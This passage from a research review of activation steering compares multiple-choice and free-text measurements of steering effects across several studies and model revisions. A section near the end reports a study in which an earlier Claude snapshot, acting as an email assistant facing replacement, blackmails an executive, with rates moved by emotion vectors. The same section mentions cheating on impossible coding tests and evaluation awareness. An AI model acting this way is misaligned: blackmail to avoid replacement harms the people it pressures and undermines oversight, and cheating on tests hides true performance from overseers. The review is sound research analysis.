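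| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 (−1.17 to 0.58) | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

These six cases cover three of the four possible outcomes.

| | Clear change in text | No clear change in text |
|---|---|---|
| Clear change in score | Hallucination, 13B | Hallucination, 7B; refusal, both models; sycophancy, 13B (the score falls) |
| No clear change in score | Sycophancy, 7B | None |

Refusal is the clearest example of a fixed-prompt effect that did not appear in generated text. Averaged over the two models, steering raised the margin of the refusing answer by 3.28, which multiplies its odds against the alternative by about 27. In open responses, the average change was −0.13 points, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18. The steering coefficient was twice as large in the open test, which rules out weak steering as the reason. The steering may instead have been too strong, since a damaged response can fail to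 refuse.

The open responses may also have had no room to change. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the refusal effect was 0.00, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00. That would happen if nearly every response scored the same with and without steering, for example because the model already refused the request. This is conjecture, but the unsteered scores for each prompt would show whether it is correct.

For hallucination, Gao and colleagues report an average rise of 1.60 points over the two models, with an interval from 0.84 to 2.44. (The values in the table average 1.51, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.) Nearly all of the rise comes from the 13B model. If we treat the two intervals as independent, the models differ by more than three standard errors, so there is a real difference between them that the average doesn't show. The 7B result is less conclusive than the refusal results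 because its interval includes rises of more than a point.

On average, steering for sycophancy lowered the multiple-choice margin by 0.48 and raised the judges' score for generated text by 1.11. The fall is clear only in the 13B model, and the rise only in the 7B model. There is good evidence that steering can make the 7B model's text more sycophantic without a gain on multiple choice, but weaker evidence that one vector pushes the same model in opposite directions.

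### Frozen doses in four models

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj tested the same three behaviours with new vectors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across Raj's seven behaviours, the average gain on new multiple-choice questions was about 12 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from pairs with shuffled labels both had average gains near zero.

Raj also used a third control, random vectors matched to the steering vector by how much they disturb the model instead of by length. Raj measured this disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For each frozen setting, Raj scaled the random vectors until they changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vector did. These controls had almost no effect on the target behaviour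 either. By the usual standards of fixed-prompt testing, the steering vectors were specific and effective.

For open responses, Raj used the doses chosen under the 3-point capability budget. The judge's scale ran from 0 to 4. We can split the results into two parts. With $S_-$, $S_0$ and $S_+$ for the average scores under negative, zero and positive steering,

$$D=\frac{S_+-S_-}{2},\qquad C=\frac{S_++S_-}{2}-S_0$$

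The directional part $D$ measures how much the score moves with the sign of the steering. The common part $C$ measures how much it moves in the same direction under both signs, which could happen if steering of that size damaged the response regardless of direction.

| Behaviour | Negative | None | Positive | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
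| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Only sycophancy has a large directional part. Refusal falls under negative steering, as intended, but also falls slightly under positive steering. Hallucination rises by about the same amount under both signs. The split into directional and common parts is approximate because Raj chose the positive and negative doses separately, so they may not be equally strong. Scores that reach either end of the scale can also produce a common part. With only 24 prompts, the directional part for refusal could easily be noise.

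One of Raj's examples shows that a response can change in ways its opening doesn't reveal. When asked how to avoid paying taxes, Llama 3.1 under negative refusal steering said it couldn't provide information on that, then listed ways to reduce a tax bill. A measurement at the first few tokens would count this as a refusal, although the full response gives substantive help. Raj picked the example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

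### New questions and new formats

Moving to open responses changes both the prompts and the readout. Raj's other tests help separate these changes. One test applied the frozen hallucination vectors to 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. Steering had the intended effect in seven of eight combinations of model and direction, with gains of 3.5 to 9.2 percentage points, and all seven intervals excluded zero. The vectors therefore worked on unfamiliar questions when the model only had to choose between two answers. The answer format seems a more likely obstacle than the question topic, although the open prompts were also different questions.

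Sycophancy shows nearly the opposite pattern. Raj built vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases, but was clear in only nine. Where the effect on the original domain was clear, the median effect on the other domain was 46.5% as large. Yet sycophancy is the behaviour that steering controlled best in open responses. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the comparison covers only two behaviours and the sycophancy test used new vectors. It is still a reason not to treat success on a second multiple-choice dataset as a substitute for testing generated text.

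The same tests make the two studies' sycophancy results look more alike. When Raj tested these vectors on their own domain, positive steering raised the probability of the sycophantic answer by only about 1 percentage point on average, while negative steering lowered it by about 7. In open responses, positive steering with the main vectors raised the judge's score by 0.48, or 12% of the scale. Gao and colleagues found a rise of 11% of their scale and a small fall on multiple choice. In both studies, a researcher who tested positive steering only on multiple-choice questions might have abandoned a vector that makes generated text noticeably more sycophantic.

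### Why the hallucination results differ

Gao and colleagues report a clear rise in hallucination in open responses, while Raj finds no directional effect. The results differ less when we compare models of similar size. Raj's positive steering raised the score by 0.22 on a four-point scale, or 5.5% of the scale. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gao and colleagues found a rise of 2.9% of the scale, with an interval from −6.5% to 12.4%. Raj's result lies well inside that interval. Their large effect, 27% of the scale, occurred in the 13B model, and Raj tested no model of that size.

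This comparison is rough, because the same fraction of two rating scales may not mean the same amount of hallucination. It also doesn't show that larger models are easier to steer towards hallucination, because that would require testing more than one model of each size. Both studies include Llama-2-7B-Chat, but Raj reports open-ended scores for each behaviour and for each model, not for each behaviour within each model, so the two studies' hallucination scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat can't be compared directly.

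The experiments differ in other ways that could matter:

- Gao and colleagues applied published vectors at a fixed coefficient. Raj's new vectors had to stay within a capability budget, so their doses may have been too weak in some models.
- Gao and colleagues stopped responses at 100 tokens, while Raj allowed thousands. A longer answer gives even an unsteered model more chances to invent something, which could narrow the gap between steered and unsteered responses.
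- In Gao and colleagues' rubric, a score of 10 covers both confident fabrication and acceptance of a false premise. A vector could make a model more willing to accept false premises without making it invent more facts, so the mix of questions and the wording of the rubric could change the result.
- Raj's average leaves out five Llama 3.1 prompts on which positive steering produced endless text. Depending on how a judge scored those five responses, the average under positive steering could lie anywhere from about 1.97 to 2.18.

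All of these explanations are conjecture, because neither study varied one factor at a time. The rise under negative steering needs a separate explanation. Negative steering could damage accuracy in general, or it could make the model deny true statements as well as false ones.

A researcher could resolve much of this by asking each held-out question with and without the answer options, using the same vector, positions and doses both times. The researcher could then check whether questions with large margin changes also have large changes in the generated text. Scoring the stored responses from both studies with both rubrics would also test the rubric's influence without generating new text.

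### When methods keep their ranking

The case for multiple choice is stronger for choosing between methods. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares CAA with three other ways of turning contrast pairs into a steering vector, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Representation engineering (RepE) uses the first principal component of the differences within pairs, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. A variant, Top PC, does the same with the activations themselves. Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a classifier to separate the two groups of activations and uses the direction it learns.

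Im and Li prove that the CAA vector minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2$$

where $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations of a pair with and without the behaviour. No other fixed vector brings the negative activations closer, on average, to their positive partners. The theorem concerns distances between activations, so whether the resulting vector also changes behaviour most is an empirical matter.

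They tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility, refusal and wealth-seeking. The multiple-choice score was the average probability of the target letter, using the coefficient that worked best for each method on separate validation questions. For the open-ended test, they removed the answer options from held-out questions, steered with coefficients of 1 and −1, and had GPT-4 score the responses on a ten-point scale. The averages below are computed from their results for each behaviour. Each gap is the score under positive steering minus the score under negative steering.

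| Method | Average gap, multiple choice | Average gap, open responses | Behaviours with the largest gap, open responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 48.5 percentage points | 1.09 | 4 of 7 |
| ITI | 23.1 | 1.65 | 3 of 7 |
| RepE | 11.4 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Top PC | 8.2 | 0.24 | 0 |

CAA had the best multiple-choice score on all seven behaviours. In open responses it was best on four and second to ITI on the other three. The two methods based on principal components did poorly in both tests. Using multiple choice to discard the weakest methods would therefore have been the right decision, which is a point in favour of the test that takes less effort to run.

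The choice between CAA and ITI is less clear. CAA does better on more behaviours, but ITI has the larger average gap in open responses, mostly because of corrigibility (7.58 points against 2.28 for CAA). Without that behaviour, CAA would have the larger average. Under positive steering, the two methods had similar corrigibility scores, 7.0 for CAA and 7.8 for ITI, but negative steering lowered the score to 0.2 with ITI and only to 4.8 with CAA. The better method can therefore depend on the direction of steering.

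The ranking of methods can carry over to generated text even when their effects don't. Suppose three methods raise the answer margin by 3, 2 and 1 logits, and change the judge's score by −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9 points. The methods rank in the same order on both tests, although all three make the behaviour rarer in generated text. Conversely, the ranking can reverse even when the sign carries over and the methods have similar effects within each test. For example, two methods might raise the margin by 2.0 and 2.1 logits, and the judge's score by 1.1 and 1.0 points.

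Im and Li's results for CAA show this difference. For refusal, CAA was the best of the four methods in both tests. Positive and negative steering gave average probabilities of 87.5% and 23.3% on multiple choice, but the open responses scored 10 and 9.6. For coordination with other AI systems, the gap was 55 points on multiple choice and only 0.22 on open responses, where both scores were 0.5 or below. Ranking the seven behaviours by the size of CAA's gap in each test gives a rank correlation of −0.46. With seven behaviours that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a larger multiple-choice effect means a larger effect on text.

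The refusal scores of 10 and 9.6 suggest that the model refuses almost everything whichever way it is steered, but the two methods based on principal components scored between 4.3 and 4.6 in both directions. If their vectors did almost nothing, the unsteered model would also score about 4.5, and CAA would have increased refusal under both signs. This is conjecture, because there is no unsteered score for comparison. RepE is an example of the remaining outcome, a change in neither test. Its multiple-choice probabilities were 64.5% and 63.0%, and its open-ended scores were 4.5 and 4.6.

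The methods may also keep their ranking because longer vectors could have an advantage in both tests, whatever the quality of their directions. The principal-component vectors have length 1, ITI sets its vector's length to the standard deviation of the activations along it, and the CAA vector keeps the length of the average difference. In the example that Im and Li plot, the ITI vector points in a similar direction to the CAA vector but is much shorter, which they give as a reason for its smaller effect on multiple choice. Im and Li also extracted new vectors for the open test, from pairs without answer letters, so their study compares extraction methods and doesn't test whether one vector's effect carries over from lettered questions to free text.

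### How the starting behaviour can change the sign

Im and Li found another reason the same vector might have different average effects on different prompts. On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, CAA lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The overall effect was still positive because gains on the other questions outweighed these losses.

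The average effect then depends on how often the model already shows the behaviour. If a share $p$ of prompts starts on the target side, with an average loss of $L$ there and an average gain of $G$ elsewhere, the overall effect is

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,G-pL$$

For refusal, $L$ was 33.5 points. If the gain on the other questions were 50 points, a figure invented for illustration, the overall effect would be positive for $p$ below about 60% and negative above it. A set of open prompts that the model mostly refuses could therefore give a negative average, even if steering worked on each prompt just as it did on the lettered questions. It is unknown whether this happened in either study of refusal. Researchers can check by separately reporting the effect for prompts where the unsteered model shows the behaviour and prompts where it doesn't.

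### Moving to summaries

Most open-ended tests use short questions, but people also ask models to summarise or rewrite texts. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering on summaries of chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each property, they computed a CAA vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mostly in that property, and added it in middle to late layers. They tried strengths from −5 to 5, usually with 250 articles per setting.

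Steering controlled the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries in all the models and datasets. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, gave these results on news articles.

| Condition | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Steering at −2 | −0.55 |
| Steering at −1 | −0.30 |
| Prompt that discourages positive sentiment | −0.30 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 |
| Steering at 1 | 0.20 |
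| Prompt that encourages positive sentiment | 0.27 |
| Steering at 2 | 0.79 |

This is good evidence that a fixed vector can change whole texts of a useful kind. The main experiment by Braun and colleagues had no multiple-choice arm, so it doesn't test whether a fixed-prompt score would have predicted these results. Sentiment and readability may also be unusually easy to carry over, because nearly every sentence of a summary can express them, whereas a refusal often depends on how the response begins. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

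The effect of an instruction in the prompt could serve as a common unit for steering effects measured on different scales. In this example, sentiment differs by 0.57 between the encouraging and discouraging prompts and by 0.50 between steering at 1 and −1, so steering has 0.88 times the effect of the instruction. If steering had three times the effect of the same instruction on lettered questions, the two ratios would be easier to compare than a change in logits and a change in sentiment scores.

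Toxicity hardly changed at steering strengths up to 2. At higher strengths, the models often repeated toxic words in loops instead of writing toxic summaries. Negative steering couldn't reduce toxicity because the unsteered summaries contained almost none. Braun and colleagues think positive steering probably failed at moderate strengths because of safety training. However, when they also added a prompt that encouraged toxicity, moderate steering produced toxic text in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model without a complete collapse in quality. A steering vector's failure under one neutral prompt therefore doesn't show that it would be harmless under a different prompt.

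The effect on wanted properties also depended on the prompt. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, an intervention strength of 0.5 with a matching instruction shifted sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one. A study of a writing task should test the prompts people will use, because a strength that works with a neutral prompt may be far too high when the user already asks for the same property.

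At steering strengths above 2, the summaries deteriorated. The models first invented facts that fitted the steering, such as good news that wasn't in the article, and then began to repeat words associated with the target property. Sentiment steering caused more invention than readability steering, and larger models' summaries deteriorated only under stronger steering. Skipping tokens whose activation had already moved past the average positive example reduced the damage but also weakened the intended effect.

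A score for the target property can't detect the invented facts. A summary with made-up good news gets a high sentiment score, and it can also be fluent and free of repetition. Coherence ratings may miss the invention too if the judge isn't given the article. For any task based on a source text, researchers need to check the output against that source at every dose. Braun and colleagues used automatic measures to compare the outputs with reference summaries, and they acknowledge that such measures may miss subtle inventions.

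### Matching a claim to its evidence

In 2024, well before these comparisons, Pres and colleagues called for better tests of steering. Gao and colleagues summarise their recommendations as tasks that match the context of use, measures that take the model's likelihoods into account, standardised comparisons and explicit baselines. Later studies follow some of these recommendations more often than others. For example, the summarisation study has a realistic task and a prompting baseline, while Raj's generation test has neither random vectors nor a prompting baseline.

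Gao and colleagues list the evidence that each kind of claim needs. One kind is selective control, meaning that steering responds to relevant differences between situations. They tested it with the NormBank pairs, such as the chef and the engineer cooking on a boat. Selective steering should make the model better at telling the two situations apart, so they counted how often it preferred the higher label more strongly in the situation that called for it. With steering, this happened 1.48 percentage points less often than with random vectors when the original letters were used, and 0.17 to 0.57 points less often in three other answer formats. The same kind of vector had raised the target's margin by 4.63, a large gain, without making the model better at distinguishing the situations.

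The first four rows below adapt their list, and the others follow from the experiments described above.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Steering raises the score of the target answer | Margin changes on held-out questions, compared with random vectors of the same length |
| The change follows the answer's meaning | The same vector after the researcher reassigns the letters and reorders the options |
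| Steering responds to the situation | Pairs of similar situations that call for different answers |
| Steering changes what the model writes | Open responses, scored independently of the multiple-choice result |
| The change in the text follows the vector's direction | Negative, zero and positive doses, with random vectors in the same generation test |
| The text remains usable | Coherence and repetition at every dose, and a check against the source text if there is one |
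| The effect holds for a particular writing task | Responses on that task, with realistic prompts and lengths |
| One method steers better than another | Effect sizes for each behaviour in the readout that matters, at matched relative doses or at each method's own best dose |

To see how the table works, take three sentences from an imagined abstract.

Suppose the evidence for the sentence "We find a direction that controls refusal in an 8-billion-parameter chat model" is that adding the vector raises the margin of the refusing answer by 3 logits, while random vectors leave it almost unchanged. This evidence supports the claim in the first row, but a reader will probably take "controls refusal" to mean that the model refuses more requests. The published refusal vectors had a similar effect on the margin and no clear effect on generated text. An accurate version would be "Adding the vector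 raises the margin of the refusing answer by 3 logits on held-out two-option questions."

Judge scores averaged over three behaviours can rise steadily from negative to positive steering even when only one of the behaviours does, so a rising average is not enough to support the claim that "the effect carries over to open-ended generation". In Raj's results, the equal-weight averages are 1.89, 2.26 and 2.45, but only sycophancy rises steadily by itself. Researchers need to report each behaviour separately and include random vectors. If their results looked like Raj's, they could write, "In open responses, sycophancy followed the direction of steering, but refusal and hallucination did not."

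Suppose a paper reports that its steering method produced larger margin changes than CAA on seven multiple-choice datasets, with no measured loss on MMLU. That ranking is a reasonable basis for deciding which methods to test on summaries, but it can't establish which will have the larger effect there. MMLU doesn't measure repetition or invented facts, so the score can't establish that the summaries will stay good either. The paper shouldn't claim that its method "preserves quality" and is "the better choice for steering summaries" until its authors have steered summaries with both methods and checked them against the articles.

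## Repeating the test on another model revision

Even a well-supported claim applies to only one set of weights, which may not stay in use for long because developers fine-tune open models and replace the snapshots behind hosted ones. To find out whether a result still holds after such a change, researchers have to repeat both the fixed-prompt measurement and the generation test, because one effect can persist without the other.

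### What can change between revisions

Further training can change the direction that controls a behaviour, the scale of the activations, the layer where steering works best, and how often the behaviour occurs without steering. For a small push, direction and scale both enter an approximate formula for the change in the answer margin:

$$\Delta m \approx a\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi$$

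Here $g$ is the gradient of the margin in the new revision (the direction that raises it fastest), and $\varphi$ is the angle between $g$ and the old steering vector $v$.

If training makes the activations longer, $g$ usually gets shorter and the same vector has a smaller relative dose. A larger coefficient can make up for this, but a change of direction is harder to correct. If $\varphi$ grows from 0 to 60 degrees, doubling the coefficient restores the push along $g$ but also adds a sideways push 1.7 times as long as the push along $g$, which may have effects of its own.

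Steering vectors trained at neighbouring layers can differ widely in how well they work. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The vectors for layers 23 and 24 gave an average accuracy of about 21%, compared with 35.5% for layer 22 and 38.2% for layer 25. The researchers traced the dip to a normalisation step at the input of layer 25. They also found that the change made by steering at an early layer is, by the time it reaches later layers, almost at right angles to the vectors trained there. If the best layer changes between revisions, researchers therefore can't assume that the old vector will work at the new layer.

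### The same push from a different baseline

Suppose steering adds 2 to the log odds of a behaviour, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the behaviour's probability. The table gives the resulting rates for three invented baselines, at this steering strength and at twice that strength.

| Rate without steering | After adding 2 | After adding 4 | Chance of no cases in 100 responses after adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
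| 20% | 64.9% | 93.2% | practically zero |
| 1% | 6.9% | 35.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 48% |

A push of 2 raises the rate by 45 percentage points from a baseline of 20%, but by less than one point from 0.1%. A researcher who generated 100 responses per arm would report a large effect on one revision and probably none on the other, although the push was equally strong in both. The change in log odds should therefore be reported as well as the change in percentage points. Both are hard to estimate from generated text when rates are very low. The answer margin on fixed prompts may still change clearly, but that wouldn't establish that the generated text changes too.

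Two revisions with the same average baseline can also respond differently to the same intervention. If every prompt has a 20% chance of producing the behaviour, adding 2 to the log odds raises the average to 65%. If a fifth of the prompts produce it 99% of the time and the rest 0.25% of the time, the average is still 20%, but the same change raises it only to about 21%, because changing the log odds has little effect on probabilities near 0% or 100%. Several unsteered responses per prompt are enough to tell these cases apart.

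### Three ways to repeat the test

A researcher with a second revision of the model can reuse the vector unchanged, reuse it with a recalibrated dose, or extract a new one, and each option tests something different.

| Test | Procedure | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reuse | Same vector, layer and coefficient | The original result holds on the new revision at this setting | The scale, direction, best layer or baseline may have changed |
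| Recalibrated reuse | Same vector and layer, with the coefficient adjusted to give the same relative dose, then a full dose curve | The old vector still controls the behaviour | The direction or best layer has probably changed, or the behaviour is too rare to detect |
| Fresh extraction | Same examples and procedure, with a new vector, and a layer and dose chosen on validation prompts | The method carries over, even if the old vector does not | The method does not work on this revision with these examples |

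If the vector fails when reused unchanged but works at the matched relative dose, the cause is probably a change of scale. If it works only at several times that dose, the direction may also have changed, and the larger dose may be compensating for the poorer alignment. The larger dose also increases the push in unintended directions, so the researcher has to check text quality again.

Extracting a new vector from the revised model can fail even where the old vector works. Some methods collect activations from responses in which the model shows the behaviour, so they can't be used on a revision that never shows it. Such a failure is stronger evidence of a lack of examples than of a model that can't be steered.

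Every test should include both readouts and random vectors, and the researcher should rerun the original revision alongside the new one. Suppose the old vector raises the answer margin by 2 logits on both revisions, but the rate in generated text rises from 20% to 65% on the old one and stays at zero on the new one. Only the fixed-prompt effect has carried over, as far as the test could detect. A researcher who relied on the good match between the two effects on the old revision, and measured only the answer margin on the new one, would have wrongly predicted an increase in generated text.

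### Vectors reused on related models

The best evidence that vectors can be reused unchanged comes from the same study by Sinii and colleagues. They trained vectors for every layer at once in base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, and in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. They inserted one version's vectors into another version of the same size. In the table, 1 means that the inserted vectors improved mathematics performance as much as the model's own vectors did, and 0 means no improvement.

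| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.94 | – | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B math | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.55 | – | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B math | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | – | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.74 | – | – |

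Thirteen of the 14 swaps kept some of the gain, which is good evidence that fine-tuning often leaves these vectors partly usable. But the median swap kept only about a third of the gain, so Sinii and colleagues' conclusion that the directions are largely preserved may be too strong for the typical case. In the 7B group, the mathematics vectors made the instruction-tuned model worse, although the same kind of swap helped at 1.5B. Testing the vectors at several strengths could show whether they were too strong for that model or pointed the wrong way.

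In all three groups, base-model vectors worked better in instruction-tuned models than instruction-tuned vectors did in base models. Part of this asymmetry may arise because transfer is scored relative to the gain a model gets from its own vectors. As a hypothetical example, suppose an instruction-tuned model gains 4 points from its own vectors and a base model gains 10. A 3-point gain from transferred vectors would then score 0.75 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.30 in the base model. A study of transfer should therefore report raw scores as well as relative ones.

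A transferred gain can also come from something as simple as the solution's opening word. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model more likely to begin its solution with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without steering, produced about 75% of the vector's gain. The swapped vectors acted at every layer, so an opening word probably can't explain all of their effect. Researchers can check how much it explains by giving the recipient the same opening word without the vectors.

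In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that reduces reflection, meaning passages in which a model rechecks its reasoning or changes its approach. They then added the same vector to two other 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and similar training data. All three models worked through 500 mathematics problems.

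| Model | Correct without steering | Correct with steering | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by | Reflection keywords per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (source) | 60.8% | 78.4% | 2.3 | 39.1 → 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 66.2% | 81.6% | 2.3 | 76.9 → 39.8 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 72.6% | 81.2% | 1.6 | 35.1 → 14.5 |

The gain was 15.4 percentage points on Nemotron and 8.6 on DeepScaleR, compared with 17.6 on the source model. The paper's abstract gives 5.0 and 6.0 for the two new models, but those figures compare the vector with an earlier steering method. In odds, Nemotron gained as much as the source model, so its slightly smaller gain in points may only reflect its higher baseline. DeepScaleR gained less than the source model in both points and odds.

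Some of the gain may depend on the length limit. The unsteered source model solved 18.2% of the problems with a cap of 1,024 tokens, compared with 60.8% at the 4,096 tokens used for the table. Steering shortened the responses in all three models, so a vector that only makes a model write less could raise accuracy by helping it finish within the limit. This benefit would shrink on a revision that already writes short solutions. Zhuang and colleagues did not extract new vectors from the two recipients, so it is unknown whether those would have worked better. They leave tests on more distant model families to future work.

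### The same behaviour, trained in differently

Two revisions that behave similarly may respond differently to an intervention. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a particular behaviour. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each behaviour into two models with about 1 billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, producing 61 model organisms.

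Six of the seven training methods were fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on documents that describe the behaviour, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, built the behaviour into the data of OLMo's original DPO stage to imitate how a behaviour might arise in normal training. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates. On test prompts, nearly all the models' rates were within 6 percentage points of the integrated DPO version's rate.

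For the steering test, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and averaged the differences over 10,000 conversations. They then added this average to the trained model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. A language model compared the steered and unsteered texts and guessed what behaviour the training had added, and a judge scored the guess from 1 to 5. The scores varied widely between training methods, even though the trained models showed the behaviour about equally often. Integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest steering score in nearly every comparison, and the order of the other methods often changed with the behaviour or the base model.

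They found similar variation with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it only by imitating another model's responses. There would have been little reason to expect this difference from how often the behaviour occurred.

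Each model organism supplied its own vector, so these results apply to extracting a new vector for each model. They don't show that a vector from one version would fail in another. The score also measures whether steering reveals a hidden behaviour on unrelated prompts, not whether it raises the behaviour's rate. The study is still strong evidence against assuming that a method will work equally well on two revisions because they behave alike.

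More reassuringly, when Szablewski and colleagues retrained the models that had learned false cake-baking facts, using the same data in two other orders, the scores hardly changed. Small random differences in training may therefore matter less than the choice of method. However, most scores for this behaviour were already low, which left less room for variation, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test with the other behaviours.

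The evidence for reliable transfer is weaker still across model families. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effectiveness varied widely. The successful swaps within Qwen and Llama are compatible with this result because they tested close relatives on one kind of task. Models from different families can differ in architecture, training data and the meaning of each entry in the residual stream. A vector may also have the wrong number of entries for a model from another family, in which case only the extraction method can carry over.

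### A blackmail test on an earlier snapshot

The revision limits the conclusions of a prominent study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors for 171 emotion words. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the activations for each set, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions that also varied strongly in neutral text.

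The researchers used the vectors in a fictional scenario where the model acts as an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers steered the model throughout the scenario, at relative doses from −0.1 to 0.1, and counted how often it used the affair to blackmail the executive.

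| Steering | Blackmail rate in one scenario |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" at 0.05 | 72% |
| "Desperate" at −0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" at 0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" at −0.05 | 66% |

This is good evidence that the vectors affect what the model generates, because the rates come from what the model wrote and did, and both vectors worked in both directions at a small relative dose. Steering towards either of two other emotions, "happy" or "sad", lowered the blackmail rate, so the effect does not simply follow from whether an emotion is pleasant.

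The dose curves also show why the blackmail rate alone can mislead. With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a dose of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. The blackmail rate fell in these cases, but the response was still harmful.

All of these rates come from an earlier snapshot of the model. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the final snapshot shows too much evaluation awareness "to ever blackmail in this scenario". Evaluation awareness means a model's responses or internal activity reflect the possibility that the situation is a test. Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes the earlier snapshot as unreleased and states that the released model "rarely" behaves this way.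 The summary also gives the 22% as a rate across several scenarios, while the paper gives it for one.

The experiment therefore supports a claim about the earlier snapshot, and the released model may respond differently to the same intervention. On the earlier snapshot, the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 multiplied the odds of blackmail by about 9. If the released model had a baseline rate of 0.1% and its odds rose by the same factor, the rate would be 0.9%, and a test of 50 responses would have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding no blackmail. The vector would then seem to have failed even though its effect on the odds was the same as before.

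Evaluation awareness could also block the behaviour in a way that a push towards desperation doesn't overcome. To distinguish this from a weaker vector, researchers could test both snapshots on scenarios where each sometimes misbehaves. The study's programming tasks, whose tests are impossible to pass honestly, are a possible starting point. Increasing the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating on them from about 5% to 70%. Sofroniew and colleagues mention the earlier snapshot only for the blackmail tests, so this result presumably comes from the final one. That makes it more plausible that the vector still affects the final snapshot's behaviour, but the result concerns cheating on code rather than blackmail.

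The study also includes a fixed-prompt test in which the model chose between two activities and the researchers compared the logits for A and B. Steering with "blissful" increased the model's preference for activities, and steering with "hostile" reduced it. But this test used a relative dose of 0.5, ten times the dose in the table above, and applied it only to the words describing the activities. The vectors also differed, and apparently so did the model snapshot. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the preference test would have predicted the blackmail rates.

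In a separate comparison, the researchers measured activations along the same emotion vectors in the base and final models to see how training had changed those activations. The activation patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The researchers assumed that the vectors kept their meaning and did not measure whether the directions had moved. The correlations make this assumption reasonable for reading activations, but they don't show that steering works equally well in both models.

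### Recording the revision and checking for drift

Other researchers can repeat a test only if they know what it ran on. For an open model, the report should include a hash of the weight files, a short string that changes if the files change. The model's public name is not enough, because the developer can update the files behind it. The report should also give the numerical precision, the tokeniser, the template that formats conversations, and the version of the serving software. For a hosted model, the closest substitute is the dated snapshot name and the dates of the test. If a study uses several snapshots, the report should state which one each steering vector came from, because using a vector from one snapshot to steer another also tests whether the vector transfers between them.

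Precision and software matter because small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. To test whether such differences change the behaviour, the researcher adds a zero-dose arm, which runs the steering code with a dose of zero on the new software, and compares the result with ordinary unsteered responses from the old software. This also catches programming errors that alter the activations even when the dose is zero.

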